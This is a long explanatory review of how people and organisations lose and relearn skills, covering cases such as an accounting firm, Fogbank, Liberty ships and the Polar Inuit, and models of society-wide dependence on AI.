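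Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no broad effect of AI on employment, and they cite three studies from 2025 that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% over the period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%. These results are compatible with a fall among the young, because a firm that keeps its experienced staff and hires fewer graduates hardly shrinks for years. The supply of skills depends more on entry-level hiring than on total employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain.

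Fewer people may also be signing up to learn programming. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, describes falling demand for coding schools. Enrolment at one school, Epicodus, dropped by more than 75% in the year to early 2024. But Epicodus did not publicly blame AI, and the review attributes the bankruptcy of 2U, a larger online education company, mostly to debt and competition. Applicants who stay away only because employers are hiring less may return when hiring recovers, but those who think programming is no longer worth learning probably won't.

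### Catching up years later

No study has followed people who skipped learning a skill and checked years later whether they caught up. Most of the learning experiments lasted less than a day. The Tennessee trial ran for two years, but it measured the effect of adding a tutor, so it doesn't show what pupils lost by letting AI do their work.

AI researchers have rarely studied the subject. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. The search would miss most work by psychologists and education researchers, who usually publish elsewhere.

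Without such a study, it's unclear whether the gap closes or widens over time. It may close by itself as people learn what they need when they need it. Many adults learn to program or manage accounts only when a job requires it. Or it may widen because people who lack the basics learn less from everything that builds on them, as the results from Sierra Leone hint. Which happens probably depends on the skill. A programmer can learn a new library at any time, but a doctor who has never learned to read a scan can't easily go back to being a trainee.

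*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers could close the gap in the evidence with existing instruments. A trial could randomly assign new trainees to use AI from the first day or to work without it for their first two years. Researchers would test everyone unaided each year. After five years, they would train those who still fell short until they met a set standard, and record the hours this took. Complete beginners would take the same course, and the difference in hours would measure the head start that working with AI had provided.

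The hardest part would be maintaining a comparison group that trains without AI. Employers would have to accept slower work from that group for two years, and if trainees behave at all like the people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, some would use AI anyway. Hospitals and firms that adopt AI late could provide a comparison without researchers assigning trainees to groups, but only while some of them still train people without it.

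## Organisations and societies that lost a skill

A trainee who never learned to work without AI can still learn from a colleague who did, but a group with no such colleague left will find it harder to recover the skill.

Organisations most often lose a skill because the people who have it leave. They also lose skills when routines lapse. If a ship's crew stops taking star sightings every evening, older sailors lose a regular chance to correct younger ones. Tools and suppliers disappear too, so people who remember a method may find that nobody sells the parts it needs. Manuals leave out tacit knowledge, and a firm may notice what is missing only when it tries to follow them.

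### An accounting firm that removed its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European firm that lost a skill to software and then had to get it back. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps other companies' books. The researchers arrived in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, and learned of the loss when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to work without a program they used to have.

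The skill was fixed-asset accounting. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the machine's life in its accounts, but tax rules may allow a different spread. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and the accounts charge €10,000 a year for it while the tax return charges €25,000. After two years the two differ by €30,000, and someone has to keep track of that difference for every machine, car and building. If nobody tracks it for several years, the difference becomes very hard to trace. The regulations give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work by doing it.

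Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program that calculated the figures and produced reports laid out like the tax agency's forms. The program could explain its calculations, and its maker offered training. The firm also put one accountant in charge of attending outside courses and teaching the others what had changed.

These precautions lapsed. The accountants rarely opened the explanations. One tuned out during internal training, expecting the program to handle any change in the law. Another answered the tax agency's questions by copying the text that the program suggested. Managers encouraged outside courses but did not require them, and nobody assessed the accountants' skills.

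In 2015 senior managers decided to run everything on one accounting system, which had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague in charge of training disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper on the same firm, add that the accountants had sent in requests for the new system but could not say exactly which features they needed. The firm left out what somebody had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns.

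Some months later, the tax agency and several clients asked why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences, because the accountants had not known the program used to do it. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

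The accountants then began relearning the work. They opened old client records in an offline copy of the program and tried to work out how it had reached its results. They studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases, had the accountants write manuals, and sent people to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

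According to the 2018 paper, one of the accountants had not done this work before the firm started using the program, so she was learning it for the first time while her more experienced colleague relearned it alongside her. If anyone had recorded how long each took to become competent, the firm would have provided a rare comparison of relearning with first-time learning.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom had done the work under both systems. The researchers did not test anyone's skill. The missing allocations are good evidence that the accountants could no longer do the whole job, but the evidence that they regained the skill is mostly what they and their managers said. The firm used the program for seven years according to the later paper and for over a decade according to the earlier one.

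### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two feedback loops. In one, an accountant finds the task tedious and hands it to the program, which works so well that she assumes nothing is wrong. She stops following the steps, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. As her skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives her more reason to rely on the program.

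The other loop involves management. The program saves time and removes errors, so the firm performs better. Managers who see good results have no obvious reason to require training, and without that requirement accountants become even less attentive.

Neither group sees the loss, because the reports stay correct. Before 2008, the tax agency routinely sent the accountants questions, but these almost stopped after the program arrived. The questions had been a nuisance, but each one showed an accountant something she had misunderstood, and the firm had no other regular test of what its staff knew.

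A simple check might have exposed the problem. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the program's report. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers look for signs like this, since it is easier to tell whether people follow and check the work than to measure their skill.

The loops are a plausible account of one firm, but they are weak evidence that other firms work the same way. The researchers adapted a standard pattern from management theory after seeing what had happened. They also showed the loops to practising accountants, who recognised the problem, but this did not test the explanation. Outside pressure can also break the loops. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that hospitals, for example, face pressure from society to stay competent, which may outweigh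 managers' complacency.

### How fast firms forget

Economists have tried to measure how quickly a whole firm loses what it learned by producing something. They start from the learning curve, the regular fall in working hours per unit as a factory builds more units. They then let experience fade:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + units built last month

Here δ is the share of experience that survives each month. If δ is 1, experience is the total number of units the factory has ever built. The fitted δ is the value that best matches the hours the factory actually needed.

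In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this method to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War, and concluded that the yards lost knowledge very quickly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay that quotes the researcher Hidalgo, puts the early estimate at 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's at 3% to 6%.

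In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, using the company's labour hours for each of the 250 planes. The hours fell until the 112th plane, which took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose for several years. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise because it assumes that experience is never lost. Lockheed's output also varied widely, from 4 to 42 planes a year. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, a single curve fitted both the fall and the rise, with 4% of experience lost each month.

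The table shows what these rates would mean for a factory that stopped production.

| Estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after a year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15% to 25% | 3% to 14% | 2 to 4 months |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 3% to 6%, possibly zero | 48% to 69%, possibly all | 11 to 23 months, if at all |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 17 months |

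Benkard estimated that doubling experience cut the hours per plane by 35% to 40%. At a rate in the middle of that range, hours are proportional to experience raised to the power −0.68. A factory that lost 39% of its experience during a year without production would therefore need 0.61^(−0.68) = 1.4 times as many hours per plane as before.

Recovery in this model is as slow as forgetting. A factory that builds two planes a month settles at an experience level of 2 / 0.04 = 50 planes. After a year's halt, the level is 31. If the factory then goes back to two planes a month, it takes 17 months to close half the gap. It could recover faster by building more planes, but it would need customers for them.

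Individuals usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the formula, a plane built after the halt adds only as much experience as one built before it, so faster relearning is left out. This may be roughly right for Lockheed, since a firm often can't get back the workers it has laid off and has to train new ones. The union contract made matters worse by letting senior workers take junior workers' jobs during layoffs and giving existing staff first claim on better positions when Lockheed hired again. One opening could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

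### People who leave and people who forget

Factory records can't show whether workers forgot a skill or the workers who had it left. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated the two by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, where each run could be traced to individual paramedics. It found both kinds of loss, with staff turnover accounting for about twice as much lost experience as the fading of individual skills.

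They describe the loss with two shares. A company keeps a share λ of the past experience of people who stay, and a share γ of the experience of people who leave, perhaps through records or habits they passed on. If new recruits learn as much from each emergency as established staff do, then

share of the loss due to turnover = (λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

share of the loss due to fading skills = (1 − λ) / (1 − γ)

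Suppose a company keeps 90% of the experience of workers who stay and 70% of the experience of those who leave. Of the 30% lost from those who leave, 10 percentage points are due to fading skills and 20 to turnover. David and Brachet found the same two-to-one ratio. Researchers who have only the firm's total output have to assume that the two retention rates are equal.

What a firm should do depends on whether it is losing skill because workers' abilities fade or because workers leave. Refresher practice helps paramedics who have grown rusty but doesn't replace those who have resigned. Remedies for the two problems can also conflict. Flexible hours may persuade people to stay, but they can leave long gaps between shifts, and David and Brachet suggest that strict schedules might keep skills fresher.

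### Why the estimates disagree

The rates differ partly because other things changed while output rose and fell. Thompson allowed for changes in the yards' mix of vessels. If a yard moves its best welders to another type of ship, its Liberty ships will take longer to build even though nobody has forgotten anything. An earlier study of the same yards, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), found that the measured rate of learning depended on whether investment in equipment was counted, and that some of the productivity gains came at the expense of quality. This uncertainty about learning makes it difficult to estimate how much the yards forgot.

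The L-1011 case has a similar problem. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports on work by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked for Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. They argued that parts shortages, strikes and taking parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones could explain most of the rise in costs. Their model closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. When they applied it to the L-1011, they found a much smaller role for forgetting, but they lacked Lockheed data on shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

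They also looked at strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which they took as evidence against large losses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at Benkard's rate of forgetting, a three-month strike would erase about 12% of a factory's experience and raise the hours per plane by only about 9%. Strikers also return to their old jobs, whereas Benkard's explanation depends on workers who were laid off and either did not return or returned to different jobs.

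Forgetting is almost impossible to detect when production is steady. Benkard notes that a 20% learning rate with no forgetting and a 25% rate with some forgetting could fit the data from a steady military programme equally well. Researchers can therefore measure forgetting only where production has been uneven, and uneven production usually comes with layoffs, shortages and rushed orders.

The kind of work probably matters too. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, based on seven years of projects at a firm of architects and engineers, found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". Such a firm keeps its drawings and calculations, and its staff may move less often than aircraft workers, though the study's summary does not cover whether either explains the result. The early estimate of 15% to 25% a month is very likely too high, and a firm's rate of knowledge loss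 seems to depend mostly on whether its people stay.

### Fogbank

Some organisations have had to recover a skill after the people who had it were gone. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in American nuclear warheads, including the W76. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facility. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, which required more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

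The agency built a new plant and tried to reproduce the old process, but the new material was not good enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained why in 2009. One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers did not know it was essential and had only set an upper limit on how much of it they would accept.

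Full records would therefore not have solved the problem, and neither would bringing back the retired workers, who had made good Fogbank partly by luck. The engineers had to find the cause by experiment, but unlike the first makers, they had working Fogbank in old warheads. The trouble delayed the refurbishment by about a year and added $69 million to its cost. The first refurbished warhead was ready in 2008, 19 years after the original production ended.

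### Navigation by the stars

The US Navy recovered the skill of navigating by the stars far more easily. A navigator measures the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant, then uses a clock and printed tables to work out where on Earth the stars would appear at those heights. The US Naval Academy dropped the subject from its required courses in the late 1990s, after satellite positioning had made it seem unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015, mainly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

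The Navy could relearn celestial navigation from people and materials that were still available. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching the skill, which international rules require of officers on merchant ships. Textbooks and sextants were easy to buy, and the Navy still had older officers who had learned the method. Students can also spot mistakes at once by checking each result against a satellite receiver.

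The academy's new lessons took only about three hours at first, enough to introduce the method but not to make anyone good at it. An officer who has worked out a few positions in a classroom might struggle on a rolling deck with half the sky clouded over. The Navy quickly recovered its ability to teach the subject, but giving a whole fleet a reliable skill is harder.

### Whether weapon design could be lost

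In a 1995 article on tacit knowledge and weapons design, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be "uninvented". They interviewed people who had worked in American weapons laboratories and found that design depended heavily on judgement. The designers' computer programs modelled an explosion only approximately, and experienced designers knew when to trust them because they had spent years comparing predictions with test results.

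MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for good, this judgement would die out with the last generation that had it. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but later designers would have to reinvent much of the skill. As evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi cited other countries' programmes. Even with detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union needed about four years to test its first bomb. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, took more than five.

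These comparisons are weak evidence, because producing plutonium or enriched uranium takes years however well a country's designers understand bombs. People reinventing the bomb would also know that it can work, which the first designers did not, and would have much better computers and machine tools. The argument is stronger for compact modern warheads than for a crude bomb, because a crude bomb needs less judgement.

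The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and a weapons designer who was 30 at the time would now be 64. Its laboratories have since tried to maintain design skills through simulations, work on existing warheads and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This may preserve much of the skill, but without a full test nobody can find out whether younger designers' judgement is as good as their teachers'.

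### The Polar Inuit

Small societies can lose skills they need to survive. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland numbered a few hundred at most and had almost no contact with other groups. In a 2011 article on how people depend on learning from one another, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich retell how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's older members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, fish spears or the long entrance tunnels that kept snow houses warm. Without these tools they could not hunt caribou or catch much fish, and their numbers fell.

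Around 1862 a small party of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, reached the Polar Inuit after a long migration. The newcomers still had skills that the Polar Inuit had lost, including kayak building, and the Polar Inuit soon took them up again. Their new kayaks followed the Baffin Island style, which suggests that they copied the migrants rather than working from memory.

The cause of the loss is less certain than the recovery. Much of the story comes from oral accounts that the explorer Knud Rasmussen collected about forty years after the migrants arrived. The British naval officer John Ross visited the Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they had no boats, so they may have lost the kayak before the epidemic. Either way, they lived without kayaks for at least four decades and apparently did not manage to reinvent them, even though the sea beside them was full of animals to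 hunt. They were short of driftwood to build with as well as knowledge, but the migrants faced the same shortage of wood.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago.

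In 2004 Joseph Henrich proposed that the Tasmanians lost skills because there were too few of them. In his model, each person in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last. Most copies fall short of the original, by a typical amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so with enough people trying, someone occasionally does better than the model. If N people are learning, the average skill changes in each generation by

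change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what poor copying loses. The second is what a large number of learners adds, because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The skill grows only if N is larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A simple skill is easy to copy, so α is small compared with β. A group needs about 600 people to keep a skill if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. An isolated group can therefore keep its simple skills while its most difficult ones get worse over many generations, until people give them up. This can happen even if there is no accident and nobody dies early or forgets anything.

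Critics dispute both the model and the facts. In 2006 Dwight Read argued that the number and complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depend on how risky it is to find food in their environment, rather than on population size. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support a general link between population and complex tools. Other archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they wanted, since seals and shellfish may have been a better use of their time than fish. Some mainland tools, such as shell fish-hooks, probably spread after rising seas had cut Tasmania off, so the Tasmanians would never have had them.

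The model shows that a small, isolated population could lose a difficult skill in this way. The evidence from Tasmania does not show that this happened there, because a decline in a tool's use leaves the same archaeological record whether people forgot how to make it or stopped wanting it.

British colonisation of Tasmania, which began in 1803, killed or displaced most of the Aboriginal population within a few decades and ended many of their practices. Their descendants have since revived some of them. In 2007 a group of Aboriginal men built a bark canoe, reportedly the first in about 170 years. They relied on old models and descriptions because nobody was left to teach them.

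### What the recoveries needed

Every successful recovery had a surviving source of the skill. The sources differed a great deal in how much they could teach.

| Skill | What had survived | Time and cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-asset accounting | The program's maker, old records, the rules | About two years before skills were clearly improving; costs not published |
| Fogbank | Some records and working samples in old warheads | Eight years from the decision to refurbish; $69 million in extra costs |
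| Celestial navigation | Teachers, textbooks, sextants | About three hours of lessons for an introduction |
| Kayaks in north-west Greenland | Migrants who built and used them | Decades without kayaks, then a quick recovery |
| Tasmanian bark canoes | Models and descriptions | About 170 years without, then one canoe |

Recovery was quickest when people who still had the skill could teach it, because they can answer questions and see mistakes that beginners don't notice. Objects and records are slower to learn from, but people can check new work against them, as Fogbank's makers did with old warheads. A group with none of these sources would have to reinvent the skill, and none of the groups covered here did so.

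That absence partly reflects which cases people write about. Recoveries get recorded, but a group that never regained a lost skill may not know it once had it. The list also favours skills that people wanted back badly enough to pay for them or copy them from strangers.

Hardly any of these groups had deliberately preserved the source they relearned the skill from. The Merchant Marine Academy taught star sights because its students needed them for their licences, and the Baffin Island migrants built kayaks because they used them. The accounting firm was rescued by a company that still sold the program the firm had abandoned. If that company had closed in 2015 as well, the accountants would have been left with tax rules that gave little practical guidance, and would have had to find someone at another firm who still did the work by hand.

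## How reversible losses could still lead to lock-in

The accounting firm got its skill back because its clients and the tax agency noticed the mistakes, and because an outside company still knew how to do the work. A society that relied on AI for most skilled work might have neither advantage. Even if each person could relearn what they had lost, the society could stay dependent because nobody started relearning or nobody was left to teach.

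### The claims

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call the danger "enfeeblement". In their scenario, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI, without any hostile takeover, because it is convenient and their competitors do the same. AI makes the world faster and more complex, until the only practical way to cope is to use more of it. People then have little reason to learn anything difficult, and they end up depending on systems they no longer understand. Hendrycks et al. count any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover as existential, even if nobody dies, so whether people could relearn the skills affects how serious the scenario is.

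In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) focus more on influence than on skill. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, people could gradually lose influence over all three, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities. A lawyer or a soldier could keep every skill and still lose influence, because nobody would need their work.

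Both scenarios are gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for ten years, people would have time to notice the skills they were losing and retrain while most experienced workers were still in their jobs.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept AI output without enough scrutiny. This evidence concerns what happens while people use AI, and further steps would be needed for them to become permanently dependent on it.

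### A workforce that stops training newcomers

How hard it is to restore a skill depends on how many people who once had it are still working. Suppose that careers in an occupation last 40 years, with equal numbers of workers at every stage, and that newcomers stop learning a skill because AI now does that part of the job. Each year a fortieth of the workers retire and untrained people replace them. After t years, the share of workers who once had the skill is 1 − t/40. If first training takes L hours and savings are S, restoring the skill takes on average

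hours per worker = L × [1 − S × (1 − t/40)]

In an illustrative case, a skill takes 2,000 hours to learn and 60% less time, or 800 hours, to relearn. After 10 years, three quarters of the workers need 800 hours and a quarter, who never had the skill, need 2,000, so the average is 1,100. The average rises to 1,400 hours after 20 years and to 2,000 after 40, when no trained teachers remain in the workforce.

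None of these inputs comes from a real occupation. The savings figure is the least certain, because researchers have estimated savings mostly for simple skills such as typing. The table shows the average hours per worker for three values.

| Years since newcomers stopped learning | Workers who once had the skill | Savings of 30% | Savings of 60% | Savings of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,400 | 800 | 200 |
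| 10 | 75% | 1,550 | 1,100 | 650 |
| 20 | 50% | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 25% | 1,850 | 1,700 | 1,550 |
| 40 | 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

After 10 years, the cost is more than twice as high if workers relearn slowly (low savings) as it is if they relearn quickly (high savings). After 30 years, it is only a fifth higher, because most workers by then never had the skill. The speed of relearning therefore matters a lot if an occupation decides to restore the skill within a decade or two, and very little after that.

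The training time needed to restore the skill never becomes impossibly long. Before the change, the occupation trained a fortieth of its workers each year, which took an average of 2,000 / 40 = 50 hours per worker per year. Over 40 years without training, it skips 2,000 hours per worker, the same amount it then needs to restore the skill. But restoring the skill all at once would take each worker about a year of full-time training. The occupation could instead resume training only newcomers, at the old rate of 50 hours per worker per year, but it would take 40 years to have a fully trained workforce again.

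A shortage of teachers is a bigger obstacle than the hours of training required. After 39 years, one worker in 40 still has some of the skill. Suppose each of them relearns it and then trains five people in a one-year course, and that graduates can teach the next course. The trained share grows from 2.5% to 15% in the first year and 90% in the second, and everyone has the skill after the third. If retraining starts a year or two later, the last trained worker has retired and nobody is left to teach. Recovery would take longer in practice because graduates couldn't teach well after one year, but even a few surviving experts would make a large difference.

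The model is too optimistic in some ways. It keeps savings constant, but someone who last used a skill 30 years ago probably needs longer to relearn it than someone who stopped last year. The trained workers are also the oldest. After 30 years they have an average of five years left before retirement, so the main reason to retrain them is so they can teach others.

It is too pessimistic if some newcomers keep learning the skill. If half of them still train, and then let the skill fade as their colleagues do, the average training needed levels off at 1,400 hours instead of reaching 2,000, and the occupation always has potential teachers. Most real occupations would probably fall between these cases, especially if they keep hiring beginners. US payroll data suggest that employers are doing so less often in jobs exposed to AI.

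### Assumptions that create a trap

In the replacement model, a skill doesn't suddenly become harder to restore until the teachers are gone. Several mathematical models from 2026 do have tipping points, beyond which a group becomes dependent on AI and stays dependent even when AI becomes less attractive. Each model relies on a particular assumption about how people learn or why they make an effort.

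The best-known model of such lock-in is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to the general knowledge that other doctors share. She doesn't benefit from that addition, so it doesn't affect how hard she studies. AI that gives accurate advice about the patient reduces her reason to study. General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it, so it shrinks as doctors study less, which makes studying even less worthwhile.

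This spiral leads to a trap only if people cut their effort very sharply when the return on it falls. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which effort falls when the return falls by 1%. The trap requires ε to be above 4. When ε is exactly 4, halving the return cuts effort to a sixteenth of its original level.

The threshold is ε = 4 because of what happens when general knowledge, X, has almost disappeared. The return on studying is then proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2), while preventing further loss takes effort proportional to X². If ε is above 4, actual effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge disappears. If ε is below 4, people study more than is needed to maintain knowledge, and even a tiny stock grows back.

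With an elasticity above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough and the AI's accuracy does not exceed a certain level. Otherwise, it loses all of it. With a lower elasticity, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but gradually and without a trap.

Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to differ widely between occupations, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, which keeps them learning even when AI answers well. An elasticity above 4 seems high for such people, though it might be realistic for someone who only wants an answer. Kallel and El Louadi also discuss a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT came out.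 This fits the model's idea that people share less when AI helps them privately, but people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, where researchers can't see it.

Another disputed assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI produces some knowledge by itself. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but it still declines unless AI can fully replace human effort. A society could therefore have plenty of knowledge and make good decisions with AI, yet depend on it because people have lost their skills.

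In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, the trap comes from how people learn. Their model follows human capability H, from 0 to 1, and the share D of tasks that people hand to AI:

change in H = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The first part represents learning and the second represents forgetting. Because learning is multiplied by (H + 0.01), people with little skill left learn very slowly. Someone at 5% of full capability who stops using AI improves about four and a half times more slowly than someone at 50%. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

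This is nearly the opposite of what relearning experiments have found, which is that people who seem to have lost a skill improve faster than beginners. The equation also treats someone who has lost a skill like someone who never had it, so if recovery takes centuries, learning the skill for the first time must too. Yet children learn mathematics within a decade or so. The assumption makes more sense for a whole society, where a shortage of skilled people also means a shortage of teachers.

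Park and colleagues estimated β, the rate of forgetting, partly from the Turkish chatbot trial and the Polish colonoscopy study, neither of which clearly measured forgetting. They write that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a tipping point.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes the related assumption that an hour of practice rebuilds more of the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems when mentors, routines and basic competence still exist. This assumption creates a threshold below which ability keeps declining even after people stop using AI. If rebuilding is instead relatively fastest from a low level, the threshold disappears and recovery is smooth.

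The threshold can also be very low. With Battu's illustrative values, ability recovers by itself after people give up AI unless it has fallen below about 5% of the maximum. These values are not estimates, so the real threshold could be much higher, but the example shows that a tipping point can exist in theory and be hard to reach.

In two other models, people copy whoever seems to be doing better. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) describes workers who either use AI or work alone. Work done alone is worth as much as the worker's skill, which is 1 for an expert. Skilled workers switch to AI in large numbers only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone uses AI, though, someone who tries to work alone starts with no skill and earns little at first. Others copy her only if she keeps going long enough to become good, and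 she may give up before then.

With Lambiotte's standard values, a population that depends on AI returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population stays in whichever state it starts in, skilled or dependent. If people relearn twice as fast, the lower limit rises to 0.49, which makes returning easier. How fast skills fade doesn't change this limit, but faster fading makes it easier to tip a population into dependence.

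A period of cheap AI could therefore have lasting effects. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, the value of AI-assisted work temporarily rises from 0.6 to 1.2. If the rise lasts 15 time units, every simulated population returns to working mostly without AI, but if it lasts 17, none does. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so this figure is only an illustration, but the model explains how a loss that each worker could reverse can persist in a group.

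Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, add that AI-assisted work may lose value as more people produce similar work. Lock-in occurs only if skill loss increases AI's appeal by more than this similarity reduces it. In one example, AI use takes off when the basic value of AI-assisted work rises to about 0.93 and collapses only when that value falls to about 0.33.

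Their model also has a minimum level below which skill never falls. Suppose similarity can reduce the value of AI-assisted work by up to 0.25 and behaviour doesn't change at random. If skills can fade to nothing, a dependent population returns to unaided work only when the basic value of AI-assisted work, before that reduction, falls below 0.25. If people always keep a third of their skill, it returns when that value falls below 0.58. Bahrick's finding that people keep some Spanish for decades would make lock-in less likely if work skills behave in the same way.

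| Model | Assumption that creates the trap | What would remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People cut effort very sharply when it pays less | An elasticity of effort below 4 |
| Park and colleagues | People with little skill left learn very slowly | Fast relearning from a low level |
| Battu | Practice rebuilds less when little ability is left | Relatively fast rebuilding from a low level |
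| Lambiotte | Relearners do badly at first, and people copy whoever does best now | Faster relearning, or support while people relearn |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Lost skill favours AI more than similar output counts against it | A large share of skill that never fades |

Not every model in this literature predicts lock-in. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI help as a perfect substitute for effort, so using more AI lowers skill in the long run. The same result implies that people could regain skill by using less AI.

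### Ways to get stuck without forgetting much

A group that doesn't know it has lost a skill may not try to restore it. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that harms to people's thinking are harder to identify early than harmful text or images, which a reviewer can inspect directly. After 10 years in the replacement model, three quarters of workers have had the training, so an employer who asks around will probably hear that the staff can manage without AI. Reliable AI makes the problem worse because it removes occasions when people would discover the loss. In simulations by Park and colleagues, average capability settles at 0.13 when a very capable AI never fails and at 0.35 when it is unavailable a quarter of the time. The figures depend on the doubtful learning equation, but the direction is plausible, since outages force people to practise and let managers see what their staff can't do.

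Competition can keep firms from restoring a lost skill even when they know they have lost it. In the illustration above, restoring a skill after 20 years takes 1,400 hours per worker. Spread over five years, that is 280 hours a year, or about 16% of a full-time job. A firm that does this while its rivals don't has higher costs, and may lose customers long before the skill is useful.

Staff can also take their skill with them when they leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models firms that can involve workers in a task that AI does better, which lowers output now but preserves the workers' skill for times when AI fails. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms that compete for staff invest less in skill than a firm that can't lose its workers. If workers care a lot, firms may invest more to attract them, especially the most skilled. One firm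 may also invest in skill while another relies on hiring from the same pool of workers.

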